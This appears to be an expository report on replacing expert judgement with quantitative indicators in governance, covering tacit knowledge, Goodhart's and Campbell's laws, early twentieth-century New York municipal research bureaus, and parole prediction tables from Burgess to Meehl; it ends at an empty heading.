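# Quantitative indicators and expert judgement in governance and oversight

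## What indicators and expert judgement are, and why one is swapped for the other

Quantitative indicators are numbers that governments, regulators and managers use to assess things they cannot count directly, such as the quality of a hospital or the danger that a prisoner poses. Expert judgement is the older method and is still in use. An officer, inspector or judge looks at the case and comes to a conclusion. Since the early twentieth century, public bodies have repeatedly tried to replace that person with a count, score, formula or model. These bodies include city governments, parole boards, defence planners, fire services, hospitals and nuclear regulators. The developers and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same choice. Whether the replacement is a good one depends on how well the number tracks what matters, how well the people it replaces did the job, and how everyone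 behaves once they know that the number affects decisions.

### The basic terms

An indicator is a number that represents the state or performance of something nobody counts directly. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* defines the technical sense as a proxy for phenomena "that are not directly measurable", and adds that people often use the word for any data about social conditions. The looser usage obscures the need to justify the link between the number and what it represents. For example, the number of meals a restaurant served last night is a count, but it becomes an indicator when someone uses it to measure how good the food is.

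A mechanical rule is a procedure that gives the same output for the same inputs, whoever applies it. "Close every restaurant that scores below 17 out of 20" is a mechanical rule. The score is an indicator, and it takes a rule or a person to turn it into an action.

Systems analysis compares alternative ways to reach an objective by modelling the cost and effect of each. A city that wants fewer cases of food poisoning might compare the cost and likely effect of hiring inspectors, training cooks or replacing old refrigerators. The analyst can rank options that the city has never tried, which is impossible with only a record of past scores, but the ranking's reliability depends on the model's accuracy. A related method, cost-benefit analysis, adds up the expected costs and benefits of a project, usually in money, and compares the totals.

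Expert judgement is a conclusion that a trained person reaches by weighing a case, without a rule that fixes the result in advance. The expert may consult many numbers and follow rules for much of the work, but two competent experts can still disagree about the same facts without either breaking a procedure. People value expert judgement for allowing this latitude, though it also draws persistent criticism.

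### What experts know and cannot write down

Some of what experts know is tacit knowledge, meaning what they can do or recognise but cannot fully put into words or rules. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell".

Polanyi's stock example of tacit knowledge is cycling. A cyclist knows how to stay upright but usually has no idea, or a wrong idea, of how he does it. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) explains this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. The cyclist attends to the ride as a whole and relies on many small muscular acts that he notices only through their result. If he turned his full attention to those acts, he would wobble. Polanyi thought that recognition works the same way. People pick out a familiar face at a glance, though any description they could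 give of it would fit millions of others. The British police of his day had witnesses assemble a likeness from a file of 550 facial features, and even then the composite could serve only as one clue among several. Medical students learn the symptoms of diseases from textbooks, but this knowledge is useless to them until they have learnt to apply it at the bedside.

If Polanyi is right, an expert who lists her reasons on request may unintentionally leave out clues she relied on, and a rule built from such lists will have the same gaps. He wrote in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that rules can guide a practitioner who already has the practical knowledge of an art, but "cannot replace this knowledge" (passage reproduced in the blog post *Resonant Thoughts*, 2020).

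That verdict does not distinguish between the three kinds of tacit knowledge that the sociologist Harry Collins describes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason", because someone is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like balance on a bicycle, and science could in principle make it explicit. Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a society and sharing its sense of what is acceptable. Collins sees no way of making it explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that some future genius might prove him wrong. All three usually occur together in one person. On his analysis, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but deciding how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable requires collective knowledge.

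Anyone who wants to replace an expert needs to distinguish knowledge that nobody has written down yet from knowledge that is hard to write down. A patient interviewer can draw out the first kind, called relational knowledge, but it is also easy to lose by accident. In the 1970s Collins visited British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes his finding that nobody succeeded using written sources alone, and that every scientist who did succeed had learned something crucial through personal contact. Some of them made a critical wire short enough only because they copied a working design, without knowing that the wire's length mattered.

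Even where an expert's knowledge is tacit, a rule may be able to do the same task, as cycling shows. Polanyi gave a formula for balance, in which a rider who tilts by an angle *α* at speed *v* must steer a curve whose radius *r* is proportional to *v*²/*α*. No human rides by working this out, but Collins suggests that a robot with faster reactions might, and he infers that this part of cycling is less tacit than it seemed. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that the robot's success is a fact about the task and leaves the human cyclist's knowledge as hard to put into words as before. The objection looks right, because whether an expert can explain her judgement is a separate question from whether a rule can match her results. A formula for predicting reoffending could therefore outperform a parole board without imitating the board's reasoning.

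### Three uses of a number

A decision-maker can use a number as information, as a limit on the options, or as a rule that determines the decision. A hospital director uses the infection rate as information when she reads it and then does what she thinks best.

A number limits a decision when law or policy sets a threshold at which it triggers a duty, a sanction or a decision, but leaves the official some discretion. Under the American Flood Control Act of 1936, the Army Corps of Engineers had to find a ratio of benefits to costs greater than one before any flood-control project could be built (Porter, 1996, *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*). A ratio above one did not oblige anyone to build the project.

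In this report, a number "replaces" expert judgement only when a mechanical rule uses it to determine the outcome, regardless of what the people involved think.

Written rules are a poor guide to whether an indicator determines decisions or only informs them. Many schemes allow an override, in which a person departs from what a mechanical rule recommends. If an official must write a memorandum to a hostile superior for every override, she may never make one, and the number then determines the outcome in practice, even though the regulations call it advice. Conversely, a formula that officially determines the outcome has little influence if the staff who enter the data can adjust the inputs until they get the result they want.

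### Why officials reach for numbers

The ordinary case for indicators is strong. A mechanical rule treats like cases alike whenever it is applied. A score lets a ministry compare three hundred hospitals that no single expert could visit, and junior staff can often apply it where experts are scarce. Someone who has never met the inspector can also read her score and compare it with another inspector's. *The Limits of Data* (Nguyen, 2024) states that "Data is powerful because it's universal", but this universality comes with a loss of context. Even *The Costs of Accountability* (The American Interest, 2015), which criticises the culture of accountability metrics, grants that decisions based on standardised measurement are often better than judgement from personal experience.

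The remaining argument is accountability to outsiders, and the historian Theodore Porter built a theory on it. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), he argued that officials quantify mainly because other people distrust them, rather than because they admire the natural sciences or believe in calculation. Members of a close-knit group can rely on each other's unspoken skill, but strangers cannot check that skill, so they ask for something they can check. Porter called quantification a "technology of distance".

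Porter's simplest illustration is income tax. A state could appoint a body of experts, "accountant-kings", to tell each citizen what he ought to pay, and Porter concedes that they might do a better job than the tax code. But their decisions would vary from place to place, and taxpayers would soon suspect them of abusing their power. So tax authorities write rules instead, and add more as accountants look for loopholes.

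His main evidence comes from the Corps of Engineers. The Corps had long planned waterways informally with friendly congressional committees, whose members wanted projects for their districts. After 1936 the sums grew much larger and so did the opposition. Electricity companies and railways sent representatives to hearings to attack the Corps's benefit figures, sampling and assumptions about interest rates. They rarely won, but they made it very hard to defend a decision on the ground that the engineers knew best. Rival agencies weakened that defence more. When the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, both wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California, the president directed that the balance of benefits between irrigation and flood control should decide which agency got the project. The two agencies calculated the benefits differently and got different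 answers. Their open dispute lasted more than ten years and pushed the government towards adopting uniform methods and hiring economists to apply them.

The engineers adopted cost-benefit accounting reluctantly, Porter stresses in *Trust in Numbers*, an essay that looks back on his book of the same name after twenty-five years. He describes his story as "not so much one of spontaneous trust as of ineluctable distrust". Leading American accountants also resisted reliance on numbers in the 1920s and 1930s. They argued that bare figures mislead and that investors would do better to rely on professional judgement. They largely lost, and the profession set up its own standards board to keep the federal securities regulator from dictating everything. Porter reads the defeat as a sign of weakness, since an elite profession may exercise discretion in matters of public interest.

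If Porter is right, the professions that end up with formulas are those too weak to refuse them, which are not necessarily those with the worst judgement. His thesis explains why officials adopt numbers, but not whether their decisions improve as a result. Rules also remove less judgement than their defenders tend to claim. Porter notes the "surreptitious acts of judgment" behind routine accounts, and *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of his book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes practitioners who privately know the errors and pitfalls of their methods while their discipline presents itself as impersonal and objective.

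### How numbers go wrong

An indicator can mislead even when no one manipulates it. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the property it is said to measure, and it suffers whenever the easily collected data cover only part of that property. Nguyen gives the example of a proposed overpass. Planners can readily document that it will speed up traffic and bring businesses downtown, but if it also cuts a neighbourhood in two, no agency routinely records that harm. The cost-benefit total will then tend to be too favourable, even though every figure in it is accurate.

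Use brings further trouble, and two "laws" describe it. People often treat them as one, but they began as claims about different things.

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set monetary targets. Each country tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had so far moved most steadily with national income, and by 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that year that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In *Goodhart's law* (2018) he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. He grants that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed the figures anyway, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst in the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.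 Selection could explain some of this, because the best-fitting of several measures will probably fit less well afterwards even if nobody uses it as a target. In *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, Steele (1999) gives the more interesting reason, which is that even a genuine regularity can depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected, and it disappears when those institutions change how they behave.

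The American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated his law in the mid-1970s, drawing on the evaluation of social programmes. The more a quantitative indicator is used in social decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the likelier it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He counted these as two laws, claimed them only for the United States at first, and admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. Police departments under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved, could fail to record complaints. They could also bargain with a burglar caught in the act, who might get a lighter sentence the more unsolved burglaries he confessed to, including, it seems, some he had not committed. In Texarkana, private contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to the test.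 Campbell still thought that such tests could be good indicators under normal teaching, which implies that a test's construct validity depends partly on the consequences attached to its results.

In Goodhart's original case, the money supply would have stopped predicting inflation even if statisticians had counted it perfectly. Campbell was concerned with people who have something to gain or lose from a number, and who falsify it or distort their work to suit it, which makes the policing or teaching itself worse. An honest audit helps against falsified records, but it cannot restore a statistical relationship that has broken down.

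Later writers blurred the difference. The best-known version is now the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart's law now commonly means that a measure tends to lose its meaning once rewards or punishments depend on it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) points out that the name now covers several distinct failures. Gaming is a narrower term that means improving a number without improving what it stands for.

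### An inspector and a checklist in one kitchen

A restaurant kitchen might be scored on a checklist of twenty items, with 17 as the pass mark. At lunchtime it scores 19. The refrigerators are cold, the labels carry dates and there is soap at the hand basin. An inspector with fifteen years' experience watches for ten minutes and dislikes what she sees. The soap is new and the basin is dry in the middle of service. A cook wipes a board with the cloth he has just used on raw chicken, and none of his colleagues looks up. Now that she has noticed the dry basin, it could go on next year's checklist, but her judgement of the colleagues' indifference would be much harder to turn into an item.

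On another day, the inspector is tired after three visits. She has known the owner for years and the floor shines, so she leaves satisfied without opening the second refrigerator, which is at 11°C. A trainee with a thermometer would have caught this, because the checklist has a line for every refrigerator. If the owner of a scruffier kitchen across the road asks why he failed and this one passed, she may be able to point only to her experience, and he could reasonably wonder whether her friendship with the other owner influenced the result.

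If the city starts closing every restaurant that scores below 17, an owner may invent entries in his temperature log, which is the kind of corruption Campbell described. Another owner may honestly meet every item on the checklist but neglect cleaning that isn't listed. If enough owners do this, even accurate scores will stop predicting who falls ill, much as Goodhart's monetary targets stopped predicting inflation. Owners can also influence the inspector by tidying up for her visit or offering her lunch.

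### What to ask of each case

Four questions put a parole board and a fire department on a common footing.

- What did the number replace? A scheme may have displaced an expert's decision, or only an expert's report to someone else who went on deciding.
- How did its makers produce the number? They chose what to count, what weight to give it and where to set any threshold, and those choices are judgements too, made earlier and often by other people.
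- Who could game it? The likeliest candidates are those who both supplied the data and stood to gain or lose by the result.
- What did a comparison with the experts show? A fair one needs the same cases, the same information and an outcome that neither side controls. Critics of a formula often compare it with an ideal expert, and its advocates with the worst one they can find.

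## American city government, 1906 to 1943: measuring what departments do

In late nineteenth-century American cities, reformers wanted to take public business away from party politicians. Political machines, the party organisations that traded jobs and favours for votes, ran nearly every major city. The best known was Tammany Hall, the Democratic machine in New York. A ward politician knew which families in his district had lost their wages and who would remember a favour on polling day. *Ideals of Order* (Horvath, 2018) points out that many machines gave direct aid to poor immigrant families and found work for people in the slums.

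Most of this knowledge was unwritten, but the Reverend Charles Parkhurst, a reformer, tried to record it. He founded the City Vigilance League in New York in 1892 and called for 1,137 volunteers, one for each election district. Each volunteer was to record the names and nationalities of his district's residents, its saloons, the brewer backing each saloon, and each saloon's dealings with the policeman on the beat. This was roughly what the ward politician already knew, but Parkhurst wanted to use it to catch officials who neglected their duties.

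Patronage also decided who headed the technical departments. *How Manhattan is governed* (1906), a pamphlet by reformers, describes the superintendent of Manhattan's sewers as "a purely political appointment" and a Tammany leader, and says the chief engineer did the practical work of running the sewers. The reformers objected to the superintendent, not the engineer. They also objected that outsiders had no way to tell whether the sewers were in good order.

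The reformers' first remedy was to find better men. From the 1870s onwards, Horvath writes, reform journals called for "good government" by "good men", and Henry Adams confided to his brother that this meant men "like ourselves or better". Some of the argument was prejudice. The journalist Charles Nordhoff wrote that the Irish, who had done well in city politics, had an "extraordinary aptitude for misgoverning cities". The reformers' low opinion of ward politicians is therefore weak evidence of how badly those politicians governed.

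The "good man" theory also disappointed its supporters. More than 245 organisations had attended the National Conference on Good City Government by 1896, but Greenberg, in *Citizenship in the Time of Budgeting*, judges them largely ineffective because their volunteer efforts rarely outlasted an election. An honest man might also do little work. By 1911 Raymond Fosdick, New York's commissioner of accounts, thought that graft was becoming difficult and unpopular and that the city was losing its money to incompetence and "loafing". He complained that appointment by merit, which kept out party hacks, also kept inefficient men in their jobs.

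### Two watchers at a bathhouse

In 1906 R. Fulton Cutting, a prominent New Yorker, persuaded the Citizens Union, a reform party, to house a new organisation, the Bureau of City Betterment. Its first secretary, Henry Bruère, tried to investigate the city's public baths, but officials denied him the records. He turned to public works in Manhattan, where the borough president, John F. Ahearn of Tammany, also refused him. The Bureau could have gone to court, but it decided "to go to work on what lay out doors" instead, Williams recounts in *The Bureau of Municipal Besmirch*.

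Bruère's staff photographed the streets and printed more than fifty of the pictures in *How Manhattan is governed*, most of them showing bad repairs. The staff called pavements "the very heart" of the borough president's work and blamed poor ones for filth, disease and frayed nerves. Readers could recognise a hole in the road without knowing any engineering, but photographs could not establish that poor pavements caused disease.

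Over five years the city had authorised nearly $3,000,000 for free public baths, and the Bureau thought nobody would justify that sum by the bathers' physical comfort alone. Two watchers recorded everyone who entered the West Forty-first Street Bath for a week and concluded that the official report had almost tripled the number. Williams dates the count to the week ending 14 January 1905, a year before the Bureau existed, and does not explain the discrepancy in dates.

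Watchers at a door might miss a few people in a crowd, but they are unlikely to miss two out of every three. The administration had supplied the official figure, which made it look good, whereas any doubter could repeat the watchers' method. Their count measured only how many people went through the door, not whether the water was clean, and it covered one bath in one winter week. It is therefore better evidence about the honesty of the official report than about the value of the baths.

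The pamphlet's most damaging charges concerned money. In November 1906 the New York Times reported its charges that Ahearn had spent $1,022,947 without public bidding and nearly $41,000 in two years on "incidentals", chiefly carfare. Mayor McClellan also belonged to Tammany, but he was in conflict with Ahearn and began an investigation. Ahearn dismissed his commissioner of public works, William Dalton, who then testified that Ahearn had offered him business opportunities if he took the blame. The city's Commissioners of Accounts examined the borough's books and issued *A report on a special examination of the accounts and methods* (1907) that July. Governor Hughes removed Ahearn in December. The aldermen promptly re-elected him, and the courts did not remove him for good until 1909.

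The indicators in this episode gave a hostile mayor, a governor and several judges a reason to investigate, but those men still used their own judgement, hearing testimony and weighing the case before reaching their conclusions. The aldermen had seen the same charges and still wanted Ahearn. Tammany ridiculed the investigators. In 1909 the parks commissioner, Henry Smith, called them the "Municipal Besmirch Society", which soon became the "Bureau of Municipal Besmirch". The investigators welcomed the nickname as free advertising.

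### Records, unit costs and budgets

By the time of Smith's joke, the organisation had left the Citizens Union and become the New York Bureau of Municipal Research. Bruère ran it with William Allen, who had worked for charities, and Frederick Cleveland, who knew accounting. The bureau's incorporating document listed its purposes as promoting "efficient and economical government" and scientific accounting, and collecting, classifying, analysing, correlating, interpreting and publishing facts about the city.

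In the foreword to the Bureau of Municipal Research's *A Department of Municipal Audit and Examination* (1907), its staff argued that inefficiency fostered the waste and corruption for which people had blamed city government, and that no government could be efficient without information. The Bureau hoped "to make public opinion itself expert in determining the value of official service", a larger aim than catching corrupt officials. Voters who could read the figures would no longer need to trust either the ward politician or his challenger.

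The report examined the Commissioners of Accounts, whose office the state legislature had created in 1873 after the scandals of the Tammany leader William Tweed. The original law let the commissioners inspect only vouchers and accounts. Frauds usually left no trace there, so in 1882 the legislature gave the commissioners power to summon witnesses and question them under oath. By 1907 the office employed seventy-five people. Its chief accountant was responsible for the wording of the examiners' reports but did not supervise the examiners. The Bureau complained of "futile audits" and found a single record of lateness in the whole office. It recommended time sheets, supervision of field work and the filing of working papers. Mayor McClellan ordered the new commissioner, John Purroy Mitchel, to carry out these recommendations.

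The investigators used the pay-rolls for 1906 to calculate how much time and money each audit had taken. They also interviewed the accountants and examiners to judge their qualifications, for which they had no formula. They concluded, among other things, that the office's engineering bureau was superfluous. The bureau, headed by Otto H. Klein, had thirteen people, who inspected street and sewer contracts and tested materials. Five years later *Efficiency in city government*, a volume from the American Academy of Political and Social Science, included an essay by O. H. Klein, presumably the same man, on securing efficiency through a standard testing laboratory.

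Much of what the Bureau taught was basic. Williams (2003), in *Measuring Government in the Early Twentieth Century*, credits it with persuading governments to make observations at all, to make them routinely and to record them on the spot. An entry that a foreman writes at the work site is harder to embellish later than one that a clerk reconstructs months afterward. Williams finds that by 1912 people measuring city government were recording inputs, outputs and results, and trying to make reports from different cities comparable.

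Budgets tied these records to money. Greenberg notes that centralised European states had budgets by the early nineteenth century, while American governments managed without them until the twentieth. If a council votes a single sum for "health", nobody outside the department can tell whether it went on nurses or carriages. Once clerks enter every payment under a heading for the kind of work it bought, and foremen record how much work they did, anyone can divide the first figure by the second. The answer is a unit cost, such as dollars per square yard of pavement. (Program budgeting, which groups spending by the purpose it serves, is a later descendant.)

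Greenberg argues that economising was not among the Bureau's stated priorities, which is hard to reconcile with the first item in its incorporating document. He is more convincing about its democratic hopes. The Bureau sent out newsletters and held lavish public fairs about the city budget. It also told its staff not to make recommendations about individual employees, only to present facts bearing on their efficiency. In principle, then, officials still decided whether to keep or dismiss an employee, but would now have to do so in front of an informed public.

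### The price of cleaning a sewer

Another kind of organisation, the efficiency bureau, borrowed more directly from industry. Its model was the scientific management of the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor, who broke repetitive jobs into small steps and removed wasted effort from each. The idea became famous in 1910, when the lawyer Louis Brandeis opposed an increase in railway freight rates and his witness Harrington Emerson, an industrial engineer, testified that scientific management would have saved the railways a million dollars a day. Like Emerson, Fosdick was estimating savings that nobody had yet made when he claimed in November 1911 that New York could save $15 million a year, or about a tenth of the city's budget.

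Fosdick set up a Bureau of Efficiency within the city government that December, under the engineer Benjamin Welton. Its mandate stated that in running its departments "the city is simply a business corporation". Welton listed eight sources of inefficiency, including improper methods, poor discipline and the absence of standards and performance records. The bureau took on Taylor and Emerson as consultants. Similar bodies appeared in Chicago, Milwaukee, Los Angeles and elsewhere. Chicago and Milwaukee had both of the types that Lee distinguishes in *Bureaus of Efficiency*: private non-profit bureaus, which pressed for reform from outside, and bureaus that worked as departments of local government.

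People associate these bureaus with the stopwatch. According to Horvath, the Bureau of Municipal Research posted men with stopwatches and clipboards at the kerb while city labourers filled potholes. Timing the work can reveal that a gang is working slowly on purpose, but not whether the patch will last the winter. A gang that fills the same hole three times may therefore look very productive.

The best-known success was in sewer cleaning. Horvath reports that its cost in Manhattan fell from $4 to 76 cents per cubic yard, but he gives no source for the figures and does not say how the bureau calculated them. If the figures are right, the saving was about four-fifths. It could well have been real, since crews may have been idle for much of the day or hauling muck with the wrong tools.

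Suppose a crew costs $40 a day and spends one day each month cleaning a stretch of sewer, removing ten cubic yards of dirt each time. The cost is $4 per cubic yard. If the crew waits until fifty cubic yards have built up, and can still clear them in a day, the cost falls to 80 cents. Cost per cubic yard can therefore improve because the city lets its sewers fill, even though residents want sewers that don't back up into their cellars. The annual cost of keeping a mile of sewer clear would have come closer to measuring what residents wanted in Manhattan, which had about 511 miles of sewers at the end of 1905.

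The figure also leaves out what happened to the men. Better tools, lower wages or a pace that injures people could all produce the same lower cost. A bureau could also change the figure without changing the work, by charging the carts to another account or measuring the muck when it was loosely heaped. An experienced sewer engineer would probably have asked about all of this. The bureau could have compared his assessment of the sewers with the new figure, but Horvath describes no such comparison. Without one, the 76 cents is evidence of little more than cheaper removal.

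### Ten cities in two months

Unit costs are more informative when several cities calculate them the same way, because a manager can then see, for example, that a neighbouring city paves a street for half the price. Not everyone had expected such comparisons to work. At a reform convention in the 1890s, the political scientist Edmund James had argued that the ideal charter depended on the city and the time.

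Bruère (1912) took the comparative approach to commission government, the most fashionable municipal reform of the day, in which voters elect a small board and each member takes charge of a department. In *The new city government*, he used a survey of ten cities that had adopted commission government to discuss municipal administration. William Sheperdson, also of the Bureau, helped collect and tabulate the material.

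The survey's design shifted the argument from city charters to the work done under them. A city could replace its mayor with a commission and still keep no record of what its street crews did. But the survey took place in August and September 1911, which allows about six days for each city if the researchers visited them in turn. That is enough time to find out whether a health department keeps records and reads them, but not to observe much of the work directly, as the watchers had at the bathhouse. A survey on this scale therefore has to rely on what officials say and the documents they produce. Differences in how cities count their work can also distort comparisons. If one city counts every doorstep call as a sanitary inspection and another counts only full visits, the first will look more industrious in the table.

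### Cost, effort, performance and result

A quarter of a century later, two researchers in Chicago tried to work out what these figures measured. Clarence Ridley directed the International City Managers' Association, the professional body for the appointed executives who ran many American cities. Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate, was a graduate student working as his assistant. They began in October 1936 with backing from the association, the University of Chicago and the Social Science Research Council, and first published their chapters in the magazine *Public Management*. *Measuring municipal activities* (Ridley and Simon, 1938) collected the chapters, and a second edition followed in 1943.

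They wrote in 1937 that a generation earlier, people had praised a city government if it was honest, and reformers had devised audits and legal checks to keep it so. The public now wanted efficiency as well, and those checks were poor guides to it. An audit can establish that the city paid for a fire engine and received one, but not whether it needed one. They thought administrators lacked practical tools for choosing between courses of action.

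Their scheme distinguished four things that earlier reports had tended to combine. Cost is the money a department spends. Effort is what the money buys, such as hours of labour and the use of equipment. Performance is the work people do with that time and equipment. Result is the effect of that work on what the department exists to achieve.

A hypothetical town shows why a fire department needs all four measures. The town spends $200,000 a year (cost), which pays for eighty firemen and six engines on duty round the clock (effort). The firemen answer 400 alarms and inspect 2,000 buildings (performance). Fires destroy property worth $150,000 and kill three people (result). If the council divides cost by alarms, it gets $500 per alarm.

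If the inspections succeed and the next year brings only 250 alarms and $80,000 of damage, the cost per alarm rises to $800. Judged by unit cost, the department has become much worse, although the town is safer and has spent nothing extra. The chief could improve his figure without falsifying anything by giving up inspections and letting the alarms return.

So the result looks like the thing to measure, and it is also the hardest to credit to anyone. Fire losses depend on much besides firemen. The Tax Foundation lists water supply, the structure of buildings, the enforcement of building laws, help from the police and the climate. A dry summer can ruin a good chief's record, and a new water main can rescue a bad one's. With only a handful of deaths a year, chance alone will move the figure. Someone has to judge how much of a change the department caused, and that person will need to know something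 about fires. (New York later tried to model part of the link between fire companies and protection when it was choosing which companies to close.)

Insurers had already avoided the problem by grading fire defences instead. The National Board of Fire Underwriters scored each town on a standard schedule, and a good grade brought low insurance rates. Critics called the schedule too exacting, but the Tax Foundation credits it with strongly influencing fire departments to become more efficient. The schedule was also much closer to a mechanical rule than anything in Ridley and Simon's book, because insurance rates depended on the grade. This creates a risk that a town will buy equipment to earn points, whether or not its buildings need it.

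Ridley and Simon claimed less for their own measures. They subtitled their work "a survey of suggested criteria and reporting forms". For some services, it is difficult even to suggest a criterion. If a health department reports more cases of tuberculosis, the disease may be spreading, or the department's nurses may have become better at finding it. A doctor who knows the district might be able to tell which, but the count alone can't settle it.

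### Facts, values and proverbs

The historian Charles Beard had raised a deeper objection before the book appeared, in a 1933 review of *Recent Social Trends*, a vast survey of American society that President Hoover had commissioned from social scientists. Beard wrote that it was an error to assume that "conclusions flow from the facts". He argued that any such inquiry ought to begin by stating its values, because the scientific method is "only a method". His review was about the federal survey, but the objection also applies to the city bureaus.

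The invented fire department supports his point. If the chief moves two engines from the tenements to the warehouse district, the damage in dollars may fall while the number of deaths rises. Even with perfect figures for both, the council would still have to decide which mattered more. A ward politician had a reason to favor the tenements, because their residents could vote. Reformers who wanted to take politics out of administration still needed some basis for the decision, and anyone who reported only dollar losses was implicitly favoring the warehouses.

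Simon instead criticised the experts in administration. In 1937 Luther Gulick and Lyndall Urwick had published *Papers on the Science of Administration*, a collection of principles for organising any large body. Simon replied in "The Proverbs of Administration" (1946) that these principles resembled proverbs, because for each one he could find an equally "plausible and acceptable contradictory principle". For example, it sounds sensible for a health department to assign nurses by neighbourhood, so that they know the families, but equally sensible to assign them by disease, so that they know the relevant medicine. Simon thought that only comparing the results of the alternatives could settle such questions, and that nobody had done this.

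Gulick was less dogmatic than this makes him sound. In the same 1937 volume he conceded that there was "apparently no one most effective system" for dividing up departments, and he thought the common man was a better long-run judge of his own needs than "any cult of experts". Still, Simon identified a real weakness in expert judgement, since a confident adviser can find a maxim to support whatever he already prefers. But Simon's remedy needs good measures of results, and the fire example suggests these are hard to get. The remedy also leaves Beard's question open, because someone must decide what counts as a result before anyone can compare two ways of achieving it.

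### What the city managers did with the measures

Accounts of the book's influence differ. ICMA, as the managers' association now calls itself, writes that its early work on measurement was so well received that it became one of many catalysts for later performance management. Jackson Tuttle, who managed the city of Williamsburg, Virginia, writes that people did little to build on Ridley and Simon in the decades that followed, and that the work was perhaps "too practical for the academics, and too academic for the practitioners". Tuttle is the more credible witness on what managers did, because he is criticising his own profession on the association's website, while the association is praising its own record.

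As a student, he used thirty measures of output to study five operations in Pensacola, Florida. Productivity seemed to be falling at the airport and in natural gas and rising in the water division, while results for the seaport and the wastewater plant were mixed. When he took his first paid job in local government, he largely stopped using measurement, which he saw as an academic exercise. He says most managers still neglect it.

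One likely reason is that Ridley and Simon attached no consequences to their measures. A manager who ignored the insurers' schedule could cost his residents money, but nothing happened to one who ignored *Measuring municipal activities*. His staff therefore also had little reason to game the figures. He still decided where to send the street crews much as he had before, based on his engineers' advice and the council's complaints.

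## Parole and bail: statistical formulas against boards and judges

The forecasts of parole boards and bail judges are easier to check than the performance of a city's street department or health office, which managers had no agreed way to assess. A parole board releases a prisoner early because it expects him to keep to certain conditions, and a bail judge releases a defendant before trial because she expects him to return to court and stay out of trouble. Within months or years, researchers can use official records to check, at least roughly, whether a forecast was right. This lets them compare a formula's mistakes with an official's, and they have worked on such comparisons since the 1920s. The formulas usually do better, but often by modest margins, and in one randomised trial the judge did better.

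### Burgess's table

The sociologist Ernest Burgess published a parole table for Illinois in 1928. According to Schuessler's *Parole Prediction* (1955), Burgess took the records of 3,000 parolees, a third from each of three Illinois prisons, and sorted the men by 21 facts, such as type of offence, nationality and number of associates. He gave each man one point for every category he belonged to in which the violation rate was lower than the rate for all parolees. For example, if 28% of all parolees broke parole but only 15% of first offenders did, every first offender got a point. Burgess added up the points and calculated how many men had broken parole at each level of score, much as a life insurer calculates death rates by age. His original table covers 1,000 men.

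| Points | Men | Share who broke parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

The table is very good at picking out safe men. Only about four of the 208 men with 14 points or more broke parole. The table is much less good at forecasting what each man will do, because most prisoners have middling scores, where the violation rate is close to the average. About 285 of the 1,000 men broke parole, so predicting that nobody would do so would produce about 285 mistakes. Following the table would mean predicting a violation only for the 110 men with six points or fewer, since most men in every other group kept their parole. This would produce about 243 mistakes, or 15% fewer. Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan made the same kind of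 comparison for 22 published tables in 1949 and found an average improvement of 16%.

The tables also went out of date, so they needed people to maintain them. Illinois produced a larger one in 1938, based on earlier parolees, and Michael Hakeem checked it against 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940. The men broke parole less often than the table predicted at every score level, by about 13% on average. Ohlin's remedy was to adjust the table each year using the record of men who had just finished their first year on parole.

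In 1934 Ferris Laune asked several inmates for their hunches about how 150 prisoners they knew would do on parole. Inmates presumably knew things about each other that no file contained, such as who had really given up crime. By 1950 Ohlin and Richard Lawrence could trace 110 of the 150 men. The hunches had done slightly worse than Burgess's method, and neither did much better than predicting the same outcome for everyone. The study did not test the judgement of parole board members. In Illinois, the only state to keep prediction tables up to date by the mid-1950s, the score was an aid to selecting prisoners for parole.

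### Meehl's question

In a short book published in 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a professional or a formula would predict a person's behaviour more accurately, given the same information. Prediction is clinical when the professional combines the information in his head, and statistical or mechanical when a fixed procedure combines it. Grove and Meehl include discussion with colleagues in clinical prediction in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, so a parole board that talks a case over is still predicting clinically.

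*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the standard source on this question, pooled 136 studies that compared statistical formulas with expert judgement in predicting human health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the experts were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. Neither had a clear lead in roughly half the studies, but even then a formula has the advantage of being cheaper to use than a panel of psychiatrists. Experience did not eliminate the experts' disadvantage, and they did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview, which is a concern for parole boards because they often rely on interviews.

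The 136 studies range well beyond crime, so their average result may not apply to a particular courtroom. Experts also still have an important role, because Meehl asked only about combining facts, and someone has to notice and record them first. A psychiatrist may correctly recognise that a patient is hostile but misjudge how much weight to give that hostility relative to the patient's steady job.

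### Why crude formulas do well

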